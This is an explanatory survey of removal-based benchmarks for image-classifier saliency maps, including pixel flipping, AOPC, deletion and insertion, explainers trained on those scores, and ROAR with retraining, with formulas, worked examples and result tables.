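# Benchmarks for saliency maps in computer vision: IROF and other removal-based tests

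## Saliency maps and the idea of testing them by removal

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". Today it is nearly always a neural network. A saliency map is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, that shows how much the pixel mattered to the network's output. People usually view it as a heatmap on top of the photograph. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) report in *xAI-CV* that researchers have drawn saliency maps for networks that detect glaucoma in images of the retina and pneumonia in chest X-rays, so that a doctor can check which part of the image led to the diagnosis.

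A saliency method is any procedure that produces such maps. Dozens exist, and they often produce conflicting maps for the same network and image, usually with no correct map to compare them against. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly. They delete the pixels that a map ranks as important, run the network again and measure how far its output falls. Much of the difficulty is that a network cannot process an image with missing pixels, so the deleted pixels have to be replaced with something.

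### What a classifier outputs

For every class c on its list, the network computes a class score S_c, a number with no fixed range. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

A class's probability can change even when its score does not. Suppose a network with three classes gives scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox. The softmax gives cat a probability of 0.87. If the dog score drops to 1, the probability of cat rises to 0.96, although its score is still 5. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they wanted to study one class at a time. Some removal-based tests record the score, and others record the probability.

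### The saliency methods that recur

The plain gradient is the starting point for most other saliency methods. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but Simonyan and colleagues approximated it with a linear function near a given image. The weights are then the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass computes them all. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the map uses the largest absolute value.

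Gradient maps tend to look like scattered noise. They can also miss an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and a gradient map would give the network's only input no importance.

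Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the backward pass. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which let positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. The ordinary gradient stops at every unit whose input was negative; Guided Backpropagation also discards negative values arriving from the layers above. The resulting maps are much sharper, but they are no longer the true gradient of anything the network computes.

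Integrated Gradients, the proposal of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with the flat spots by starting from a reference image r, usually all black, and fading it in a straight line into the real image x. The method averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the change in each pixel. If g_i(t) is the derivative of the network's output F with respect to pixel i at the blended image r + t(x − r), the value for that pixel is

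$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

The values add up exactly to F(x) − F(r), the difference between the network's output for the image and for the black reference. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

Gradients fluctuate sharply between images that a person could not tell apart. To smooth out these fluctuations, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. The same method can be applied to Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) defines two variants. SmoothGrad-Squared squares every value before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the copies instead of the mean. Both can change a pixel's value substantially. If its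 derivative is +3 in half of the copies and −3 in the other half, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while both variants give it 9. If its derivative is 3 in every copy, SmoothGrad gives it 3, SmoothGrad-Squared gives it 9 and VarGrad gives it 0.

Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds small grids, or feature maps, that each respond to some visual pattern and preserve its rough position. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks used in the paper, and software then enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

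LIME and RISE need no gradients or other access to the network's internals. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches and records the network's output each time. It then fits a simple linear model to the results and uses each patch's weight as its importance. RISE covers the image with many random masks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), it scores each pixel by averaging the network's output over the masks that left that pixel visible. Both methods are slow, and LIME took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes per image for one large network.

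### Why looking at a map cannot settle whether it is right

Faithfulness is the degree to which a saliency map reflects what the network used, whether or not the map looks plausible to a person. A faithful map can easily differ from a plausible one. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. A map that highlighted a stethoscope would have looked much more sensible to most viewers, but it would have been wrong if the network was sorting people by gender. When the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This is consistent with the Grad-CAM map, though rebalancing the data might have improved accuracy whatever the map had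 shown.

The same problem arises with maps that look bad. Smilkov and colleagues concede that nobody can know in advance whether the speckle in a gradient map is an artefact or correctly shows that the network depends on scattered pixels. Lacking a better test, they judged their own method by eye and found its maps more coherent, but coherence describes how a map looks to a viewer. They also point out that some methods multiply the map by the image, which can add the photograph's outlines to a map that had none.

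Guided Backpropagation is the standard example of a method whose saliency maps look convincing but can mislead. Its maps are crisp and full of recognisable detail, yet Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical in a photograph containing both animals. Sarpong and Commey recount an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which the maps looked much the same after the network's learned weights were replaced with random numbers, so the maps can hardly show what the network learned.

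Ribeiro and colleagues note that an explanation is usually fully faithful only if it describes the whole model, so complete faithfulness is too much to ask of any saliency map. They ask instead for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation matches the network's behaviour on images close to the one being explained. This standard is more modest, but it still requires a way to check whether a map meets it.

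### Why there is no correct map to compare with

Saliency maps can't be checked directly against the truth because, as Hooker and colleagues point out, anyone who already knew which pixels mattered to the network wouldn't need a saliency method. Outlines that people draw around the object can't fill this gap, since they show only where the object is, and a network may also use its surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where their method gave weight to the leaf as well as the butterfly. An evaluator comparing that map with a hand-drawn box around the butterfly would count the weight on the leaf as an error, even though the network may have used the leaf.

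Disagreement between two methods does not prove that one of them is broken, either. Sarpong and Commey show this with a network that outputs the product of its two inputs, x₁x₂, evaluated at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients with the reference point (0, 0) gives each input half of the credit. With the reference point (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second input, because the first input does not change between (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both calculations are correct, but they measure changes from different starting points.

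Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that they could not evaluate saliency methods by experiment. When a network's output changes unexpectedly after an image is altered, the cause may be a flaw in the saliency method, a flaw in the network, or the alteration itself, and they could think of no test that separated these. They instead set out axioms, such as the rule that two networks with identical outputs for every input must receive identical maps, and derived Integrated Gradients from them. The axioms rule out some methods, but they leave open the choice of reference image, and several popular methods were not designed to satisfy them. Deciding whether Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad better explains a particular network still requires a measurement.

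### The common recipe

Covering parts of an image to find out which ones matter is as old as the gradient map. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the procedure for convolutional networks, sliding a patch across the image and recording how the output changes at each position. Removal-based tests apply the same idea to an existing saliency map, and nearly all of them follow five steps.

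1. Rank the pixels of an image by their values in the saliency map.
2. Remove a share of them, say the top 10%.
3. Put something else in their place.
4. Run the network on the altered image and record its output.
5. Repeat with larger shares, plot the output against the share removed, and summarise the curve by the area under or above it.

The area matters because the end points of a curve carry little information. Suppose a network gives "gazelle" a probability of 0.9. As the tester removes 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels, the probability falls to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 with one map, and to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 with another. Both curves start at 0.9 and end at 0.1, but the first averages 0.23 after removal and the second averages 0.5, because the first map ranked the influential pixels higher. If the removed pixels are replaced with a fixed colour, all curves must meet once every pixel is gone.

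### The choices every test has to make

The recipe leaves several choices open, including the unit of removal. A tester can delete single pixels, square blocks, or segments, which are connected patches of similar pixels found by an algorithm such as SLIC (LIME also uses segments, but calls them superpixels). Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so deleting one and leaving the next may take little away from the network. Single pixels are also too fine a unit for Grad-CAM, which computes 196 values for a photograph that may have 50,000 pixels. The map is stretched to fit the photograph, so the ranking of pixels inside each cell comes from the stretching and not from the network.

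Removal tests also differ in the order of deletion. Most relevant first (MoRF) starts at the top of the ranking, and a good map should make the output fall sharply early on. Least relevant first (LeRF) starts at the bottom, and a good map should keep the output high for as long as possible. Switching between the two orders can reverse a ranking of saliency methods. The tester must also decide how to rank negative values, since sorting by absolute value puts a strongly negative pixel near the top, while keeping the sign puts it at the very bottom.

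The replacement value is what a test puts in place of a deleted pixel: black, the mean colour, a blurred copy, random noise, or a reconstruction from the surrounding pixels. Many papers call it the baseline, a term also used for the reference image in Integrated Gradients. No value is neutral for every image. For example, replacing the pixels of a black ball with black removes nothing. The choice of value can also affect which saliency method ranks highest.

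Replacement also raises the objection that has motivated most of the work on these tests. A photograph with a tenth of its pixels blacked out is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on, so the network's response to it may be arbitrary. The score may fall, as Sundararajan and colleagues put it, simply because the network "has never seen anything like it in training". A tester can accept that risk, look for less disruptive replacements, or train a new network on altered images so that they are no longer out-of-distribution. Hooker and colleagues chose retraining, which takes a lot of computation and means that the test is run on a different network from the one the map describes.

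Testers also have to decide what to measure. Some record the class score or the softmax probability for each image, and others record the share of a test set that the network still classifies correctly. As in the three-class example above, the softmax probability of one class also depends on the scores of the others, so deleting the dog from a photograph of a cat and a dog can raise the probability of "cat" without changing the cat score.

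### Control rankings and rank correlation

A falling curve means little on its own, since deleting enough of any photograph will ruin the prediction. Testers therefore compare it with the curve from a control ranking, which orders the pixels without using the network. Hooker and colleagues use two controls, a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which is a fixed formula that gives high values where brightness changes abruptly, mostly along edges. A useful saliency method should beat both. The Sobel filter is a particularly good control because its output resembles a drawing of the object, so it would look convincing to a viewer even though it contains no information about the network.

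Researchers usually compare rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the same items, regardless of the underlying values. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If one test ranks four saliency methods A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, the correlation is 0.8. The same measure can compare how two saliency maps rank the pixels of an image. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six explanation methods on four tasks and found a median correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

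## Region perturbation, deletion and insertion

The first removal-based tests ran the unmodified network on altered copies of an image. Researchers still use these tests widely because they need neither retraining nor hand-labelled images. Their computing time depends mainly on the number of forward passes (single runs of the network on one image).

### Pixel flipping

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) tested their own saliency method, LRP, on handwritten digits. LRP passes the network's output for a class back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units below in proportion to their contributions, so the pixel values add up to the output. Positive values mark evidence for the class and negative values evidence against it.

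The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small images in which almost every pixel is either black or white. Bach and colleagues coded white as −1 and black as 1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 turned one into the other. They flipped the pixels with the highest relevance scores first and averaged the network's output for the correct digit over about a thousand threes and a thousand fours. The output fell steeply, but it fell much more slowly when they began with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero. In their illustrations they flipped 1% of the pixels at a time, so working through a whole image takes about 100 forward passes.

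Some of the pixels that mattered most were blank, because a 3 differs from an 8 partly in being open on the left. Flipping the highest-ranked pixels turned threes into eights. As with the butterfly on the leaf, comparing the map with an outline of the object would have been a poor way to evaluate it.

Digits suit this procedure unusually well because a flipped pixel still has a colour that the network was trained on. The pixels of a photograph have no natural opposite, and Bach and colleagues point out that a grey box can hide a flower but not a grey road. They also concede that digits slightly favour their method, because networks learn them well and probably recognise them by much the same strokes as people do.

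### Region perturbation

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs, replacing squares of 9 × 9 pixels instead of single pixels. The tester divides the photograph into a grid of about 600 squares, ranks them by the saliency map and replaces them one at a time with random colours, starting with the most relevant. The term "most relevant first" (MoRF) comes from this paper.

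The score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and f is the network's output for the class it originally predicted, then

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

where L is the number of squares replaced and the angle brackets stand for the average over all test images. Suppose the output starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 as the tester destroys three squares. The differences are 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the AOPC is 1.2/4 = 0.3. A map that ranked the same three squares in a worse order, with outputs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, would get 0.2. High is good. Nguyen and colleagues give a version that starts the sum at k = 1 and divides by L, which makes every score 1% larger when L is 100 and does not affect the ranking of methods.

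Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the order of the most relevant regions. They used random colours because they considered a region relevant if destroying it in an arbitrary way, rather than one specific way, lowers the output. They repeated each run ten times to average out the randomness. Each saliency method therefore needed 1,001 forward passes per image, or about five million for one dataset of 5,040 images. Two configurations took roughly 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

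Samek and colleagues compared three methods with a random order on photographs of objects from ImageNet, the standard collection for image classifiers, and on two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. LRP came first on all three. The deconvolution method from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which runs the network's filters in reverse and discards negative signals on the way, came second. The plain gradient came last, and on SUN397 it did worse than the random order. Samek and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. First, a gradient shows which tiny changes would move the output, not which regions the output depends on. Second, the network that classified the SUN397 scenes was trained on MIT Places, so its gradients may have been erratic on unfamiliar pictures.

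All five researchers had also worked on LRP. They argue that the test does not inherently favor LRP, because it assumes only that a good map ranks regions by relevance and does not use the rule by which LRP values add up. That seems right, but LRP had few competitors. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM did not exist yet, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

### Deletion and insertion

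*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two tests that became standard, deletion and insertion, along with the RISE method itself. In deletion, the tester blackens the N highest-ranked pixels of the original photograph, records the probability of the predicted class, and repeats with the next N until every pixel is black. The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. It lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores N original pixels at a time, in the same order. Here a larger area is better, because the probability should rise early.

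Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write both tests compactly. Let x be the photograph, r the black or blurred image, and M_k a mask that equals 1 at the k highest-ranked pixels and 0 everywhere else. The altered images are

$$x^{\text{del}}_k = x\,(1 - M_k) + r\,M_k, \qquad x^{\text{ins}}_k = x\,M_k + r\,(1 - M_k)$$

and each score is the average probability over all k. The formulas show how closely the tests are related. Inserting the top 30% of the pixels gives the same picture as deleting the bottom 70%, so with the same r, an insertion curve is a least-relevant-first deletion curve read backwards.

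Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred image as r for insertion and a constant colour for deletion. When pixels are restored onto a plain canvas, their outline can resemble an object. An oval patch, for example, may lead the network to classify the image as a balloon. A blurred start has fewer sharp edges, and they report that it raised the insertion scores of every method. Blur worked badly for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both choices are sensible, but they make the two scores differ in replacement value as well as in direction.

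A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so one curve takes 50,176/N + 1 forward passes, where N is the number of pixels altered per step. With 224 pixels per step, deletion and insertion take 225 passes each. With one pixel per step, they take 50,177 each. Some studies save time by altering only part of the image. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists examples that stopped at 3.6%, 30% and 50% of the pixels. Scores from these partial curves are not comparable with those from complete curves.

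In the original comparison on ImageNet, RISE came first, followed by LIME, Grad-CAM and a sliding grey or black patch, in both deletion and insertion and on both networks tested. On ResNet50, deletion scores ranged from 0.108 for RISE to 0.142 for the sliding patch, and insertion scores from 0.727 to 0.662. The table doesn't include a random ranking, so readers can't compare these scores with those of an arbitrary pixel order. RISE can also be expected to do well when the test blackens pixels, because its random masks (8,000 per image for ResNet50) black out parts of the photograph too.

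### What an order of pixels leaves out

AOPC, deletion and insertion use a saliency map only to rank the pixels, and ignore the values themselves. Suppose one map divides the credit among four regions as 80, 10, 6 and 4, and another divides it among the same regions as 28, 26, 24 and 22. The first map gives most of the credit to one region, while the second spreads it almost evenly. Both rank the regions in the same order, so they get the same scores on all three metrics.

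A newer measure, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), takes the map's values into account by checking whether the network's confidence changes in step with the share of the map's total value that the tester has removed or restored. This can reverse a comparison. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) tested two variants of Integrated Gradients on the Inception-v3 network. BlurIG, which fades the photograph in from a blurred copy, scored 0.758 on insertion, higher than the 0.709 for their own method, FRInGe. On the insertion form of MAS, FRInGe scored higher, with 0.761 to BlurIG's 0.735.

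The scores also depend heavily on the first few steps. Once the probability has fallen close to zero, the rest of the deletion curve adds almost nothing to the score, whatever the order of the remaining pixels. A map can therefore get an excellent deletion score by ranking a few very sensitive pixels first, even if it ranks the other nine tenths of the image badly. That may be good enough for someone who wants to know which small patch can break a prediction, but it is a weak basis for trusting the whole heatmap.

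### When deletion and insertion disagree

A pixel can be important because the prediction fails without it, which is closer to what deletion measures, or because it is enough to produce the prediction, which is closer to what insertion measures. The two tests can give different results when a photograph contains the same evidence twice.

Suppose a photograph of two goldfish is divided into four regions, one for each fish and two of background. The network gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.9 if at least one fish is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Map P ranks one fish first, then the background, then the other fish. Map Q ranks a background region first, then both fish, then the remaining background. With insertion, P reaches 0.9 immediately and averages 0.9 over the four steps, while Q starts at 0.1 and averages 0.7. With deletion, P leaves the second fish visible until the last step and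 averages 0.7, while Q removes both fish within three steps and averages 0.5. P therefore does better on insertion, and Q does better on deletion.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove a general version of this for two single-step criteria, one that removes the selected features and one that keeps only those. The two criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithful" does not specify what an explanation should claim about the network, and that testers have to justify their choice of criterion by the intended use. On this view, deletion and insertion can disagree without either measurement being wrong.

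*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reported such a disagreement on ImageNet. A version of LRP tied for the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.014, but scored only 0.28 on insertion. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, but its deletion score was three times as high as LRP's. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that sharp maps do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they add more of the useful surroundings early.

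That paper and *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) both recommend relying on deletion. They argue that the early steps count most, and that early deletion images are still close to the real photograph, while early insertion images are nearly blank. The argument is reasonable, but both papers also propose methods that score worse than RISE on insertion. *Look at the Variance!* does include a random baseline. A method that measures importance by covering patches of the image, much as a removal-based test does, scored below that baseline on insertion in three of four comparisons.

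*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, November 2026) includes a table that shows how much the two scores can differ. The table compares nine explanations of bird classifiers on 200 photographs from CUB, a collection covering 200 species. Most of the entries are classifiers that produce their own explanations, for example by matching parts of the bird to typical parts learned in training. One entry, IsoPartFormer, is the researchers' own. The scores are percentages of the network's confidence on the complete photograph.

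| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Rank | Insertion (high is good) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.1 | 1 | 80.3 | 6 |
| B-cos ViT | 14.7 | 2 | 36.9 | 9 |
| SOP | 16.1 | 3 | 93.8 | 1 |
| PDiscoFormer | 16.6 | 4 | 86.2 | 3= |
| IsoPartFormer | 17.2 | 5 | 86.2 | 3= |
| ProtoPFormer | 30.5 | 6 | 88.4 | 2 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 30.8 | 7 | 78.6 | 7 |
| ProtoViT | 48.1 | 8 | 82.3 | 5 |
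| ProtoPNet | 53.0 | 9 | 53.7 | 8 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.11, largely because of B-cos ViT, which is second-best on deletion and last on insertion by a wide margin. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.5. B-cos ViT's class score is, by design, an exact sum of contributions from individual pixels, so its map correctly breaks down the score for the original image. This evidently does not guarantee a good benchmark result once pixels change.

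It is unclear why B-cos ViT does so badly on insertion. Its top-ranked pixels may be ones whose removal disrupts the network's prediction but which are not enough to identify a bird. Or this network may need most of a photograph to make a high-confidence prediction, in which case no map would score well. The table cannot separate these explanations, because nearly every row tests a different network. A score of this kind always reflects the network as well as the map. Samek and colleagues had already found, on a collection of small images (CIFAR-10), that AOPC tended to rise with accuracy as a network trained.

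SOP's first place on insertion also needs careful interpretation. SOP explains a prediction through groups of image regions, but on these photographs the groups overlapped almost completely. When Tomczyk and colleagues removed the groups one at a time, the actual effects had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with the contributions SOP had assigned them, compared with 0.94 for the parts in IsoPartFormer. A map can apparently rank first on insertion by locating the whole bird, while giving little information about which parts of it mattered.

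Tomczyk and colleagues comment that both tests favour maps that concentrate on the few pixels to which the network is most sensitive. Their own method gives every pixel in a part, such as a wing, the same value, so the order of those pixels is arbitrary. They have an interest in making this point, but it follows directly from how the scores work.

### Saliency methods trained on the test

If deletion and insertion define a good map, a developer can train a network directly to produce maps that score well. Schinagl and colleagues did this in April 2026 with an "explainer", a second network that takes a photograph and a class and outputs a saliency map. It learns to minimise essentially the deletion score minus the insertion score, measured on the classifier under study.

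Sorting pixels gives training no useful gradient, because a small change to one pixel's value has no effect on the order until it passes another pixel's value, when the order changes abruptly. Schinagl and colleagues replace the hard order with a soft one, in which a region can be, say, 70% among the top ten. The altered images then change smoothly with the map, so the explainer can learn from the classifier's response. To save computation, they rank the cells of a coarse grid instead of single pixels and sample 16 steps of each curve.

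On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with the ViT-B/16 classifier, the explainer's deletion score of 0.138 was better than those of all eight existing methods in the comparison. Its insertion score of 0.611 was close behind the best of theirs, 0.638. Three extra training steps on each test image improved the scores to 0.122 and 0.649, both better than any competitor's. Without those steps, the explainer produces a map in 0.016 seconds, while a rival method that searches for the best order separately for each image takes more than 13 seconds.

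Such scores show that the training worked, but they are much weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same scores from a method not trained on the test. A map might also reach a low deletion score by highlighting pixels that confuse the classifier when blackened, whether or not the classifier relied on them for the original photograph. Schinagl and colleagues themselves warn that training on single pixels could "exploit high-frequency artifacts" and so target weak spots of the particular architecture. The coarse grid, which changes size and position at random during training, is partly meant to guard against this, as is a penalty on isolated bright pixels.

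Their main reply to the charge of circularity is to test the maps on measures they did not train on, using 5,000 ImageNet images for the first two:

- On MAS, their explainer scored 0.471, slightly below the 0.497 of the method that searches image by image.
- On ROAD, another removal-based test, which fills the gaps with a noisy estimate from neighbouring pixels, it came first with 0.555, against 0.543 for the runner-up.
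- On a benchmark that compares maps with outlines of the object, using a related classifier, it came a close second to the image-by-image method.

These results make it unlikely that the explainer has only learned to exploit one replacement colour. But they are less independent than they look, because MAS and ROAD still remove or restore pixels in the order of the map, so a map that exploits a classifier's weaknesses could do well on them too. The benchmark with object outlines tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

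Two other experiments in the paper bear more directly on faithfulness. In the first, Schinagl and colleagues used maps from an explainer trained for one classifier, ViT-B/32, to explain another, ViT-B/16. The difference between insertion and deletion scores fell from 0.715 to 0.650, but still exceeded the 0.624 of the image-by-image method, which was applied to ViT-B/16 itself. They take this as a sign that related networks rely on similar parts of an object. It also means that a map can score very well without any information about the particular network it is meant to explain.

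In the second experiment, they added a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses and trained the classifier further, until it recognised all sunglasses pictures that had the circle. The existing explainer, which had not been trained on this version of the classifier, still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. The map moved to the circle only when they adjusted the explainer on the test image using the altered classifier. The fast version of the method therefore estimates from its training which features classifiers tend to use, and it can miss a shortcut that a particular classifier has learned since.

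*Explanation-based Training* optimises the classifier itself by adding deletion and insertion terms to its training, so that the network learns to respond to removal as its explanations predict. That may well be useful, but a good score on such a network is weak evidence of how the same saliency method would do on one trained without these terms.

Weaker forms of the same problem are harder to spot. Martino and Tschiatschek chose the settings of FRInGe using a combined score that included deletion and insertion. In their study, BlurIG did best of the ten existing methods on both tests. They suggest that it may have benefited because it builds its maps by gradually blurring the photograph, and they also used blur to remove pixels.

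Papers in 2026 still routinely report deletion and insertion, but usually alongside other measures. Martino and Tschiatschek add MAS and a test of how well a map predicts the effect of small random changes. Schinagl and colleagues average their main results over black, grey and blurred replacements. Tomczyk and colleagues put the pixel scores in a supplement and rely mainly on removing whole parts of the bird. In their 2025 overview, Nguyen and colleagues still list AOPC, deletion and insertion among the main measures for saliency maps, and add that no available measure is an absolute standard.

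## ROAR: removing pixels and retraining the network

With deletion, insertion and region perturbation, a tester cannot tell whether the output falls because the removed pixels mattered or because the altered images are out of distribution. Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, to separate these causes. They delete the pixels that a saliency method ranks highest from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels held information that the remaining ones lack.

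### How much damage the alteration does by itself

Hooker and colleagues first measured the problem without any saliency method, by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the dataset's mean colour. A standard ResNet-50, which classifies 76.68% of intact test photographs correctly, got only 0.5% of the altered ones right. When they trained the same architecture from scratch on altered photographs, its accuracy rose to 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels therefore cont ­ains enough information to identify most of the objects, probably because neighbouring pixels are so similar. They argue that a replacement colour is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it as uninformative.

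The retrained network may have learned a new way of recognising objects from scattered pixels, so its 63.53% accuracy does not show how the original network used those pixels.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives an example of this failure. With 75 small squares of a photograph blacked out, a ResNet-50 tended to classify it as "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle". The paper also reports a removal-based test of LIME maps. On the original ResNet, maps made for that network scored about the same as maps made for other networks. On a ResNet retrained with half of the squares missing, the maps made for it scored higher than the others, as they should.

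Vision transformers cut a photograph into patches and process them as a set, so a tester can leave patches out instead of painting over them. When patches were left out, ordinary and retrained transformers gave much the same results. The case for retraining is therefore much stronger for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 than for transformers tested this way.

### The procedure

For each saliency method, ROAR has four steps.

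1. Train a network on the original dataset and use it to compute a saliency map for every training image and every test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of the pixels in each image with the mean colour, and make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train five new ResNet-50s on each copy, starting from random weights.
4. Average the accuracy of the five networks on the test images of the same copy.

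Low accuracy is good because it means the saliency method found pixels that the new networks needed. The five repetitions reduce the effect of chance in training. A ROAR score describes a saliency method's performance on a whole dataset, whereas a tester can compute a deletion score for a single photograph.

Hooker and colleagues applied this to 18 estimators, their term for saliency methods and their variants, on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). Together with a companion test that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, this required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks, five per dataset. Computing the maps was also a large job, because combining Integrated Gradients (25 steps) with SmoothGrad (15 noisy copies) takes 375 gradients per image, or about 500 million for ImageNet.

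### A toy dataset with a known answer

To check the procedure, Hooker and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew the informative features. Each example x is a list of 16 numbers:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The values z, η and ε are random and change with every example, while a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features depend on the label. All 16 contain η, noise that is typically much larger than the signal.

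Hooker et al. fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, it stayed flat until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear. Only ROAR, which retrains the model, therefore identified the ranking as bad.

The example is less one-sided than it looks, because the best linear model does use the 12 uninformative features. It estimates η from them and subtracts it from the other four. Deleting them undoes the subtraction, so the drop in accuracy reflects the model's real dependence on them. The flat ROAR curve correctly shows which features carry information about the label, but a saliency map is supposed to describe the model, and the falling curve correctly shows which features the fitted model needed.

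### The results of 2019

The table gives the average percentage accuracy of networks retrained after 90% of the pixels were removed. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared are the versions computed from plain gradients.

| Ranking used for removal | Birdsnap | Food-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
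| Random order | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Sobel filter | 44.3 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 | 70.4 |

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random order and the Sobel filter at this level. The gap was smaller at lower levels, and Guided Backpropagation beat the random order by 1.6 points on Birdsnap when 10% of the pixels were removed. Without retraining, the same three methods had appeared to work.

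Ordinary SmoothGrad generally did not help. When it was applied to plain gradients on Birdsnap, deleting the 90% of pixels it ranked highest lowered the retrained networks' accuracy by less than two points, to 65.0%. It did improve Guided Backpropagation on the same dataset, where accuracy after deletion fell from 59.8% to 47.7%, but deleting pixels in random order still lowered accuracy more.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than both controls on all three datasets, whichever method they were built on. Plain gradients were the best base method on ImageNet and Food-101, and Guided Backpropagation was the best on Birdsnap, where both variants reduced accuracy to 5.2%. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why the two variants did so well, but noticed that they tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

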